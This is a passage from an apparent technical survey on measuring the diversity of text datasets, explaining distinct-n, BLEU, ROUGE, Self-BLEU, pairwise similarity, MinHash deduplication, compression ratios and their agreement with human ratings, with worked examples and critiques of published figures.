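The training data scores highest in every column, and the Pythia and GPT-Neo results follow the same order. Much of the greedy gap arises because greedy decoding gives every paragraph that opens with the same three tokens the same continuation. With four-token prefixes, which repeat less often, greedy decoding rises to 0.323 on 20,000 samples and ancestral sampling to 0.572, while the training data stays at 0.709.

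The shortfall under ancestral sampling suggests that the model's own distribution is narrower than the corpus's. A model that had learned the corpus's probabilities perfectly would score about the same as the corpus when sampled this way.

Doubling the sample lowered every score. Ancestral sampling scores higher than nucleus sampling at equal sample sizes, but nucleus sampling on 10,000 samples (0.588) scores higher than ancestral sampling on 20,000 (0.558). The gap between ancestral sampling and the training data widened slightly, from 0.142 to 0.151 for distinct-2 and from 0.047 to 0.063 for distinct-3.

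Wu and Farnia don't define the denominator, and their calculation must differ from the obvious one, because a two-token continuation contains one bigram and no trigrams, so distinct-3 should be undefined. Perhaps the program joined the continuations or included the prefixes. Without a definition, the scores are hard to compare with those in other papers, though the order within the table shouldn't be affected if the program treated all four rows alike.

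They treat distinct-n only as supporting evidence because it ignores which prefix each continuation belongs to. Their main measure, an entropy score that accounts for the prefix, gave the same order, as did a simple count of country names. In Stirling's terms, the model in the OLMo setting lost more balance than variety. The greedy continuations mentioned 82 countries, compared with 95 in the training continuations, but the UK and the United States made up about 40% of the greedy mentions, compared with 13% of the training mentions.

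### The four test sets

The denominator in the table is the number of n-grams, counting only those within a single text. The copied essay again has 250 types, and the paraphrases have 15 words each.

| Set | distinct-1 per text | distinct-1 pooled | distinct-2 pooled | distinct-4 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.50 | 0.0005 | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 |
| Template | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
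| Paraphrase | 0.93 with one repeat | 0.20 to 0.27 | probably above 0.6 | probably near 1 |
| Random-word | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pooled distinct-n handles the copied set well. However long the n-grams, at most one in a thousand is distinct.

The ranking of the template and random-word sets reverses between n = 1 and n = 2. At n = 1, the template set scores twice as high because it is much smaller, as with the type-token ratio. At n = 2, the random-word set gets an almost perfect score, because 50,000 words can form 2.5 billion different pairs and the set contains only 499,000. EAD also gives the random-word set an implausibly high score, 1.64 with V at 30,522, although Liu and colleagues describe values above 1 as extremely rare.

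The template set's score also rises with n, even though its texts differ only in the last word. At n = 5, each text is a single, distinct 5-gram, so the score is 1. Joining the texts into one string raises distinct-2 from 0.25 to 0.40 and distinct-4 from 0.50 to 0.80, because each noun then also appears in n-grams that extend into the next request.

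## How are BLEU and ROUGE turned into measures of diversity?

BLEU and ROUGE score how many word sequences one text shares with another, whereas distinct-n pools the word sequences of the whole dataset. Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translations against human-written references, and Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to do the same for summaries. To measure diversity, researchers use other texts from the same dataset as the references, so a lower score means a more diverse dataset.

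### BLEU

BLEU is based on precision, the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Simple precision is easy to exploit. For example, "the the the the the the" would score 6/6 against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", because every word in it occurs there. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the clipped precision is 2/6.

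The usual version, BLEU-4, combines the clipped precisions for sequences of one to four words:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for bigrams and so on, and the fourth root makes the result a geometric mean. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the text. The fragment "on the mat" has perfect precision for one, two and three words, but it is half as long as the full sentence, so the penalty multiplies its score by 0.37.

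Take "the cat sat on the mat" as the text and "the cat lay on the mat" as the reference.

| n | n-grams in the text | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

BLEU-2, which uses sequences of up to two words, is 0.71, and BLEU-3 is 0.50. BLEU-4 is 0 even though the two sentences differ in only one word, because no four-word sequence matches and a geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero.

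Zero scores were rare in BLEU's original use, which adds up the matches over a whole collection of translations before calculating the score. They are common when scoring single short texts. Programs often avoid them by smoothing, or adjusting the counts slightly. In the example, replacing zero match counts with 0.1 gives a BLEU-4 of 0.25, while adding one to the top and bottom of every fraction except the single-word one gives 0.49. Two programs can therefore give very different scores for the same texts.

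### ROUGE

ROUGE-n is based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the text. For the two sentences about the cat, ROUGE-1 is 5/6 and ROUGE-2 is 3/5. These equal the precisions above because both sentences have six words.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is "the cat on the mat", five words long, so ROUGE-L is 5/6. Changing one word shortens the subsequence by one word, but in the BLEU example it left no matching four-word sequences.

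ROUGE-L depends on word order. For example, "On the mat the cat sat" contains the same six words as "the cat sat on the mat", so ROUGE-1 is 1. Their longest common subsequence has only three words, so ROUGE-L is 0.5.

Recall depends on which text is the reference. "The cat sat" covers half of "the cat sat on the mat", while the longer sentence covers all of the shorter one. Diversity researchers usually want one number per pair, so programs combine precision and recall into an F-measure. For ROUGE-L, this is twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the combined length of the two texts, which gives 6/9, or 0.67, for this pair.

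### Self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues introduced Self-BLEU in *Texygen* (2018) to compare text generators. Many of these were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to tell its output from real text. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a small family of very similar sentences. Ordinary BLEU does not reveal this because, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out, a generator that always outputs the same sentence from the reference collection gets a perfect score.

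Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the generated sentences, each scored with all the others as references. Zhu and colleagues trained six models on 10,000 image captions and compared their output. MLE is a conventionally trained language model, and the other five are GANs. The last column is ordinary BLEU against captions the models had not seen, where higher is better.

| Model | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-3 | Self-BLEU-5 | BLEU-4 on unseen captions |
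|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.408 | 0.305 |
| MaliGAN | 0.918 | 0.781 | 0.437 | 0.257 |
| SeqGAN | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.489 | 0.294 |
| RankGAN | 0.959 | 0.882 | 0.618 | 0.264 |
| TextGAN | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.746 | 0.277 |
| LeakGAN | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.780 | 0.355 |

LeakGAN's output matches the unseen captions best but is the most repetitive on two of the three Self-BLEU scores, so its quality score alone would be misleading. The choice of n matters, as it did for distinct-n. At n = 2, the models score almost the same and TextGAN looks more diverse than SeqGAN, but at n = 3 TextGAN is the most repetitive model. Zhu and colleagues also write that every model was less diverse than the training captions, but they give no Self-BLEU score for the captions.

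### The number of references

When BLEU has several references, an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them. Extra references can therefore raise the precision but never lower it, so Self-BLEU rises with the size of the dataset.

The random-word set is an extreme case. If we score one of its 500-word texts on single words only, about 1% of the words match with one other text as the reference, 63% match with 100 references, and more than 99.9% match with all 999, even though the texts are equally random each time. Extra references also weaken the brevity penalty, because BLEU bases it on the reference closest in length to the text, and a large set nearly always contains one of about the same length.

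The 2019 GAN paper criticizes Zhu and colleagues for not reporting how many sentences they used. Its own experiments scored each of 1,000 generated sentences against the other 999.

A common solution is to draw the same number of texts, k, from every dataset and calculate Self-BLEU within each sample. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses this approach to compare sets of test prompts that differ in size. It notes that the score from one sample only estimates the average over all possible samples of k texts, so averaging the scores from several samples gives a steadier result.

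Some researchers use a different definition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes Self-BLEU as the BLEU similarity between all pairs of texts, so that each comparison has only one reference. The three short texts from the distinct-n section show the difference:

*the cat sat* / *the cat ran* / *the dog ran*

When the other two texts are used as joint references, "the cat ran" has a BLEU-2 of 0.71, because "the cat" matches one reference and "ran" matches the other. The average over the three texts is 0.43, compared with 0.19 when BLEU-2 is averaged over separate pairs.

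The definition probably explains why published scores vary so much. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports Self-BLEU scores for 500 news articles and their summaries, and seven of the nine sources score 0.003 or less. Unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero for any pair that shares no four-word sequence, which is true of most pairs of news texts. Summaries by the models Mistral (0.036) and StableBeluga (0.047) scored higher. A stock opening phrase would raise the score by giving many pairs a four-word sequence in common.

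The direction of the scale also varies. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports 1 minus Self-BLEU, so a higher number means more diversity.

### Criticisms of Self-BLEU

The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that several papers used Self-BLEU to show that their models produced diverse text, but that others criticised the metric. Semeniuta and colleagues, for example, reported that it was weak at detecting mode collapse in GANs.

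One reason Self-BLEU can fail is that it only compares wording. If a generator collapsed to a single idea but kept rephrasing it, few sequences would match and Self-BLEU would be low. Errors also lower the score, since a garbled sentence rarely shares four-word sequences with other sentences. The survey's general defence against this second problem is that researchers rarely use diversity scores alone, because more diversity can mean lower quality. Zhu and colleagues followed this practice and reported ordinary BLEU as well.

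A quality score doesn't fully solve the problem, because most generators have a temperature setting, and raising it lowers Self-BLEU but usually makes the text worse. A model can therefore beat another on Self-BLEU at one temperature and lose at another. Comparing models over a range of temperatures shows whether one is more diverse at the same quality.

### Mean pairwise similarity

The other approach is to score every pair of texts separately and average the results. Researchers also call this the homogenization score. For N texts, it is:

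hom = Σ sim(d, d′) / (N × (N − 1))

The sum runs over every text d and every other text d′, so each pair counts twice, once in each direction. The similarity function sim can be ROUGE-L, BLEU or a score based on a model's embeddings.

Padmakumar and He used it to test whether their three groups of writers produced similar essays. They compared each essay only with the nine others its group had written on the same topic, which makes 450 pairs per group. As with AttrPrompt's synthetic news, including pairs on different topics would dilute the average, because those pairs overlap little.

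To compare content more than phrasing, they also had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to about seven key points and compared the lists using ROUGE-L. The mean score was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT group's essays were significantly more similar than those of either other group, and the difference between the other two was not significant. However, the significance test assumes that the essays' scores are independent, and they are not, because two essays that resemble each other both get a higher score. The effect is also small, with the InstructGPT mean about 8% above that of people writing alone.

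Published formulas normalise the sum in different ways. Padmakumar and He divide each essay's total by the number of other essays and then average over all essays, which gives the formula above. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* prints a single sum over all pairs divided by N − 1, which is N times too large, so a program that follows it will give scores that grow with the dataset. With 500 texts and an average similarity of 0.1, the printed formula would give 50. The paper's scores lie between 0.07 and 0.13, so its own program must compute the mean.

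Mean ROUGE-L also tends to rise with text length, because longer texts contain more common words that can line up in the same order. In the news data, the full articles scored 0.118 and their first three sentences 0.105. GPT-4's summaries and the journalists' own make the fairest comparison because they are close in length, averaging 55 and 52 words. GPT-4's summaries scored 0.098 and the journalists' 0.074, so GPT-4's overlapped about a third more.

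### What an average hides

Mean pairwise similarity can be low even when most of a dataset is redundant. If a dataset contains ten unrelated texts, each copied 100 times, 990 of its 1,000 texts are redundant. But each text is identical to only 99 of the other 999, so if unrelated texts score 0, the mean pairwise similarity is 99/999, or about 0.10. If unrelated texts score a more realistic 0.10, the mean rises to 0.19, only slightly above the 0.166 for Padmakumar and He's InstructGPT essays.

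The table shows other datasets of 1,000 texts, again assuming that unrelated texts score 0. The nearest-neighbour score is each text's similarity to the most similar other text, averaged over the dataset.

| Different texts | Copies of each | Redundant texts | Mean pairwise similarity | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 99% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
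| 100 | 10 | 90% | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When a dataset contains many copies, mean pairwise similarity is roughly 1 divided by the number of different texts and hardly depends on how much of the dataset is redundant. A dataset with 100 different texts scores about 0.01, which looks excellent even if 90% of the dataset is duplicates.

The nearest-neighbour score detects all of these cases but does not distinguish them, because one copy of a text is enough to bring its score to 1. The score also rises as a dataset grows, because each text has more chances of finding a close match. Self-BLEU with all other texts as references behaves similarly and is also 1 whenever every text has a copy. Reporting the share of distinct texts as well would distinguish 500 pairs of identical texts from ten texts that each appear 100 times.

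The same problem occurs in practice with datasets built from templates. In *PBBQ*, Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2025) built a set of 37,742 Persian questions for testing language models for social bias. They filled 276 templates with different names and phrases, producing about 137 questions per template on average. The average Self-BLEU was 0.27, which they interpreted as high diversity.

If they had scored each question against all the others, similar questions from the same template should have pushed the score much higher. They may have averaged over pairs of questions, most of which come from different templates, or scored the templates before filling them. Their average type-token ratio of 0.74 also can't be the ratio for the pooled questions, because thousands of questions from a few templates reuse the same words. Scores for the unfilled templates would show that the templates are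 varied, but not that the 37,742 questions are.

### Comparing billions of pairs

A dataset of N texts has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 50,000 texts make about 1.25 billion pairs, and doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the work. ROUGE-L is also slow for each pair, since the usual method fills in a table with a cell for every pairing of a word in one text with a word in the other. Two 16-word instructions need 256 cells, and two 500-word essays need 250,000. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* left out the pairwise scores for instruction datasets because it estimated run times of 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

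*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls Self-BLEU intractable for large collections for the same reason. But Self-BLEU as originally defined doesn't require comparing every pair of texts. A program can go through the dataset once and record, for every n-gram, the highest and second-highest number of times it occurs in a single text. These two counts are enough to clip each text's n-gram counts against all the others, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

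Random sampling works well for estimating mean pairwise similarity but badly for finding copies. If the scores of individual pairs typically differ from the mean by 0.1, then 10,000 random pairs give the mean to within about 0.001. But if every text in a set of 50,000 has exactly one copy, only about 2% of the texts in a random sample of 1,000 will have their copy in the sample too. The sample would look almost free of copies, although half of the full dataset is redundant.

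Hashing finds copies without comparing every pair. For exact copies, a program converts each text into a short code and looks for repeated codes, which takes one pass through the data. MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s for finding similar web pages, extends the idea to near-copies:

1. The program lists the distinct n-grams in each text, often five-word runs. The similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together (the Jaccard similarity).
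2. It applies a hash function, which turns each run into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity.
3. It repeats this with, for example, 100 hash functions. Each text now has a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of matching numbers estimates the similarity.
4. It splits each signature into, for example, 20 bands of five numbers and compares only texts that agree on at least one entire band.

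With these settings, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 become candidates more than 99.9% of the time. At 0.5 the chance is 47%, and at 0.2 it is 0.6%. The program therefore skips nearly all unrelated pairs.

MinHash can't replace ROUGE-L on short texts. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word essay affects only five of its five-word runs, so the similarity is still 0.98. The sentences "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the mat" have two five-word runs each, and all of them include the changed word, so their similarity is 0, compared with a ROUGE-L of 0.83. Shorter runs reduce this problem, but they also make unrelated texts look more alike.

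### Overlap as a filter

Dataset builders also use overlap scores to decide which texts to keep. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and used GPT-3 to generate more. Each prompt included eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L with every existing instruction was below 0.7. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions.

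The cutoff limits each text's nearest-neighbour score, so it removes duplicates that an average could miss. A dataset of ten texts copied 100 times each would shrink to ten texts. Two 16-word instructions can share up to 11 words in the same order, since 11/16 is 0.69 and 12/16 is 0.75.

The filter compares wording, so it can reject a prompt on a new topic and keep two prompts that ask for much the same thing. If it has already kept "Write a poem about rain", it rejects "Write a poem about divorce", because the two share four of five words and score 0.8. With the F-measure, it accepts "Write a poem about the French Revolution", because the longer ending lowers the score against the rain prompt to 0.67. It keeps both "How can I sleep better?" and "Suggest ways to beat insomnia", because they share no words.

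The order in which instructions arrive also affects which ones the pool keeps. Suppose instruction B is too similar to both A and C, but A and C are different enough from each other. If B arrives first, the pool keeps only B, whereas if A arrives first, it keeps A and C.

Wang and colleagues also compared the new instructions with the 175 seeds by finding the most similar seed for each and plotting the ROUGE-L scores. Many new instructions had little overlap with any seed. A plot is more informative than an average because it shows a cluster of near-copies as a separate bump. Neither the plot nor the filter measures correctness. When one of the researchers examined 200 generated examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were valid in every part.

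Later pipelines kept the rule. *SeRL* (2025), in which a model writes its own practice questions, still compares each new instruction with all existing ones, using a threshold of 0.7. It adds limits on length and difficulty, among other checks.

### Where to set the threshold

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SeDi-Instruct*, considered a cutoff of 0.7 too strict because the filter discarded about half of the instructions that GPT-3.5 generated, and they had paid for each one. At 0.85, it discarded about 20%. To collect 10,000 instructions, they would need to generate about 20,000 at 0.7 and 12,500 at 0.85. This 37.5% reduction is close to the 36% fewer requests that they measured.

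They also found that the filter rejected a growing share of instructions as the pool grew. This happens because each new instruction must differ from more existing ones. A cutoff of 0.7 is therefore stricter for the fifty-thousandth instruction than for the hundredth, and two datasets of different sizes filtered with the same cutoff have not been filtered equally strictly.

To compensate for the looser threshold, Kim and colleagues sorted the instructions into 16 clusters and trained on batches with one instruction from each cluster. They also replaced the seed instructions that had produced many rejects. A model trained on the result averaged 46.9 on four tests, slightly better than the 46.1 of a model trained on ordinary Self-Instruct data. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell what the threshold contributed.

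Padmakumar and He varied only the threshold, so their essays provide a cleaner test of sensitivity to it. They grouped similar key points using 1 minus ROUGE-L as the distance, then counted each group as one distinct point. The threshold is the largest distance allowed within a group, so a higher threshold merges points that have less in common. The table shows the share of distinct points at four thresholds.

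| Writers | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 98.2% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 54.3% |
| With GPT-3 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 77.9% | 51.4% |
| With InstructGPT | 95.0% | 87.7% | 73.8% | 49.4% |

The share for unaided writers falls from 98% to 54%, so a figure for "distinct ideas" means little without its threshold. The three groups stay in the same order across the thresholds, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any individual number.

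### The four test sets

The Self-BLEU column uses unsmoothed BLEU-4 with all other texts as references. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 texts would remain after applying a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.7.

| Set | Mean ROUGE-L over pairs | Nearest-neighbour ROUGE-L | Self-BLEU | Texts left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Template | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
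| Paraphrase | probably 0.1 to 0.2 | somewhat higher | near 0 | nearly all |
| Random-word | about 0.005 | about 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 |

All four columns show that the copied set is repetitive, which per-text scores and MTLD did not. The template set also scores as repetitive, because any two of its texts share four of their five words. Distinct-1 had ranked it above the random-word set. But the filter would keep only one of the 1,000 poem requests, although writing a poem about tungsten and writing one about divorce are quite different tasks.

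The paraphrase set looks about as diverse as a collection of unrelated news articles. "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" and "In the Andes, tea never comes out hot enough" have no words in common, so their BLEU and ROUGE scores are 0. The random-word set gets the best score in every column because two of its texts share only about five of their 500 words, and rarely in the same order.

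## Do the measures agree with one another and with human judgement?

The random-word set has the best ROUGE-L score of the four test sets but only the third-best pooled type-token ratio. If real datasets change rank between measures as easily, the choice of measure can determine which of two datasets looks more diverse.

### Nine scores on the same news summaries

Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues tested this in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. They had six language models (GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral, StableLM, StableBeluga and Flan-T5) summarise 500 articles from each of two English news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM. For comparison, they also scored the articles, each article's first three sentences, and the human-written summaries.

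They calculated nine scores, including five already mentioned: MATTR, HD-D, the n-gram diversity score, Self-BLEU and mean pairwise ROUGE-L. A sixth, mean pairwise BERTScore, compares words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning.

The compression ratio, original size divided by compressed size, is higher for repetitive text because a program such as gzip replaces any string that appeared recently with a short pointer to the earlier copy. An essay that shrinks from 3,000 characters to 1,200 has a ratio of 2.5. Joining all the texts into one file makes repetition across texts count too, but gzip searches only the previous 32,000 or so characters, about 5,500 English words. In a set of 500-word essays, it can compare each essay with only about the ten before it, so the order of the texts affects the score, as it does for MTLD.

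The part-of-speech compression ratio replaces each word with a tag for its grammatical class, such as verb or adverb, and compresses the tags. This detects sentence patterns that recur with different words. In the essays written with InstructGPT for Padmakumar and He's study, "It is fairly common to hear" and "It is probably impossible to keep" have the same six tags, and the pattern occurs 12 times in 100 essays.

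Self-repetition looks for four-word sequences that a text shares with other texts:

self-repetition = average over texts of ln Σ (Nᵢ + 1)

The sum runs over the four-word sequences in one text, and Nᵢ is the number of other texts that contain sequence i. A higher score means more repetition.

The published scores for CNN/Daily Mail cover nine sources (six models and three kinds of human text). The table ranks them by each score and compares the rankings using Spearman's correlation. A positive figure in the second column means longer texts tend to score as less diverse. The last column uses the fact that shorter texts usually score as more diverse, so if a model's summaries are shorter than a human text and still score as less diverse, the gap is probably real.

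| Score | Correlation with length | Correlation with compression ratio | Models less diverse than a longer human text (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | 0.92 | – | 2 |
| Part-of-speech compression ratio | 0.67 | 0.78 | 5 |
| N-gram diversity score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Self-repetition | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Mean ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Mean BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.66 | 0.47 | 3 |
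| MATTR | 0.70 | 0.88 | 5 |
| HD-D | 0.43 | 0.63 | 6 |

These correlations are rough because they come from only nine sources, but they fit the main finding of Shaib and colleagues, that the compression ratio correlates closely with most of the other scores and only weakly with Self-BLEU and BERTScore. The compression ratio ranks the sources in almost the same order as the n-gram diversity score does.

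The paper describes Self-BLEU's correlation with length as low, and the correlation on the scores themselves is close to zero (−0.07). The rank correlation is higher because most sources score within 0.003 of zero, and ranking ignores how small the differences between them are.

The last column doesn't match the paper's prose, which reports that MATTR showed no difference between human and model text and that part-of-speech compression showed the most difference. In the published scores, five of the six models score below a longer human text on MATTR, and all six do on HD-D.

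### What self-repetition measures

Self-repetition mostly measures length. If a text shares no four-word sequence with any other, every Nᵢ is 0, and the score is the natural logarithm of the number of four-word sequences in the text. The news articles average 452 words, or about 449 such sequences, which gives a score of 6.11. Their actual score is 6.22. The human-written summaries average 52 words, which gives 3.89, and their actual score is 3.84.

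Scores can fall slightly below this floor when text lengths are uneven, because unevenness lowers the average of their logarithms. Uneven lengths probably explain why Llama 2 and Flan-T5 scored as more diverse than shorter human texts on self-repetition. Llama 2's summaries score 4.16, but would score 4.64 if all had the average length.

Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting both compression ratios, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, along with the length of the texts. One reason is that compressing a file takes one pass, whereas pairwise scores can take days or weeks on a large instruction dataset. They also argue that the recommended scores carry different information because they correlate weakly with one another. But a low correlation can also mean that one of the scores mostly reflects noise or text length. When they cut the summaries to equal length to remove the effect of length, model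 text was less diverse than human text by the compression ratios and Self-BLEU, while BERTScore barely varied.

### Five instruction datasets at equal length

The paper also scores five instruction datasets. People wrote the requests in Open Assistant and Dolly, and the task descriptions in Super-NaturalInstructions. Language models wrote most of Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions.

On the full datasets, Dolly had the best compression ratio and Open Assistant the third best. But Open Assistant has about 35 times as many words as Dolly, and its instructions are six times as long. When Shaib and colleagues drew the same number of instructions from each dataset and cut them to the same length, Open Assistant ranked first and Dolly third.

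| Dataset | Instructions | Average words | Compression ratio, equal length | Part-of-speech ratio, equal length | Self-repetition, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 84,437 | 78 | 2.37 | 5.40 | 1.74 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 4,550 | 93 | 2.46 | 1.84 | 4.86 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 12 | 2.83 | 5.50 | 2.24 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 10 | 3.30 | 6.04 | 2.02 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 66,010 | 38 | 6.04 | 8.42 | 5.60 |

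Self-repetition does separate the datasets at equal length, because length no longer dominates the score. All three scores rate Unnatural Instructions as the most repetitive. Super-NaturalInstructions ranks first on part-of-speech compression but fourth on self-repetition. The paper offers no convincing explanation for the dataset's part-of-speech ratio of 1.84, which is about a third of the next lowest and may be a processing error.

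Equalising length by cutting a 78-word request to match a very short one discards most of the request, and drawing a few thousand instructions from 84,000 hides repetition in the rest. The result is a fair comparison of openings, but a dataset builder may want a different comparison.

### The four test sets

Measures can also agree with one another and still be wrong. The table ranks the four test sets by six scores, where 1 is the most diverse. The compression ratios are estimates for gzip.

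| Score | Copied | Template | Paraphrase | Random-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled TTR | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MTLD, texts joined | 2 or 3 | 4 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Pooled distinct-2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean ROUGE-L | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Compression ratio | 4 (over 100) | 3 (about 5) | 2 (about 2.5) | 1 (about 2) |
| Self-repetition | 4 (13.1) | 3 (6.9) | 1 (2.5) | 2 (6.2) |

Distinct-2, ROUGE-L and the compression ratio rank the sets in the same order, with gibberish as the most diverse and 1,000 paraphrases of one fact second. Self-repetition ranks the paraphrases first because they are short. It gives the template set 6.9, the same score as a set of 1,004-word texts that share nothing.

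### People rating small sets of responses

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked how to check a diversity score when nobody knows the true diversity of a set of texts. They produced sets whose diversity they controlled and tested whether a score could recover the level of diversity they had set.

They did this in two ways. First, they varied a model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 and collected ten responses to each prompt. The prompts were four-sentence stories to end, Reddit comments to reply to, and three-word openings to complete.

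Then they asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, and to pick one of those responses and rephrase it five times. Both sets use varied wording, but only the first varies in meaning. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one worker's first set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?". The second set includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

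Other workers rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. The table gives Spearman correlations with the setting the researchers controlled. Distinct-n here is an average over sequences of one to five words.

| Setting | Score | Story endings | Reddit replies | Short openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature | Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
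| Content | distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content | Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n detects temperature better than people do, but it is much worse at detecting varied content. Because the content setting has only two values, a score with few ties can't correlate with it above about 0.87, and the human ratings of story endings came close to that maximum. Tevet and Berant also separated the two kinds of set using a single cut-off on each score. The best cut-off on distinct-n sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, compared with 81% to 95% for human ratings and 50% for guessing.

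They conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a response, not its meaning, which would explain why a word-counting score tracks temperature better than readers' judgements do.

People rated either the similarity of each pair of responses, which was then averaged, or the whole set at once. The pairwise ratings cost three times as much and tracked temperature less well (0.74 against 0.81 on Reddit replies). Mean pairwise similarity also averages over pairs, so it may not reflect how readers judge a set. Workers also struggled with sets of more than ten responses, so human ratings can check a measure on small sets but not its score for a dataset of 50,000 texts.

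### People rating essays

Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis (2021), in *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements*, asked raters to judge the lexical diversity of argumentative essays by native and non-native writers of English. This is a more direct test than Bestgen's, which compared indices with ratings of essay quality.

Of three properties compared with the ratings, abundance (the number of types) predicted them best, followed by volume (the number of tokens) and variety (how little the words repeat). Abundance and variety together explained 74% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86. Whether the writer was a native speaker made almost no difference.

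So readers credit a longer essay for its additional words, although most lexical diversity research has tried to remove the effect of length. An index that does so completely also removes part of what these raters meant by diversity. Raw counts still favour larger datasets, but the result supports counting types at a fixed length, as Treffers-Daller and colleagues recommended for essays.

### Why raters mix diversity with quality

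In a pilot with graduate students, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor responses. Readers probably judge a set's diversity by how many different meanings they find in it, and a garbled sentence adds none. For example, the high-temperature story ending "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was" raises distinct-n because its word sequences are unusual, but it doesn't give the story another ending.

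To counter this, they had workers rate the quality of one response first and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters may still have marked down garbled sets, which would be another reason their ratings followed temperature less closely than distinct-n did.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, took the opposite approach and made quality part of the definition. The task was to write a plausible sentence using a few given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". Three models wrote sets of four sentences for each of 1,497 word lists. The researchers then made some sets less diverse by swapping in paraphrases, and lowered the quality of others by asking for nonsense or by shuffling the nouns or all the words.

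When asked which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o picked the second one 87% of the time. The researchers therefore had it score each set five times on a scale of 1 to 5 and compared the averages.

They tested 12 diversity scores against these judgements. Scores based on wording, such as Self-BLEU and distinct-n, were reliable on well-written sets but often failed on the poor ones, where nonsense scored high. They could also be misleading on well-written sets. In one example, four versions of "the couple and their dog walk in the park" scored 0.593 on 1 minus Self-BLEU, higher than the 0.486 for a set that included a couple who left the dog at home. Scores based on embeddings did better overall.

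The evidence against word-based scores is weaker than it looks, though. The prompt told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, so a score that rewards unusual wording was bound to disagree with it on shuffled sentences. Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against five human annotators, who agreed with it 80.6% of the time. But all 70 pairs came from the well-written sets, so they did not check its judgements of the nonsense, where the word-based scores failed most.

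Whether gibberish counts as diverse depends partly on how we define diversity. Either way, people who want varied training data don't want gibberish, so they need to check quality separately when they use a word-based score.

### Is model text less diverse than human text?

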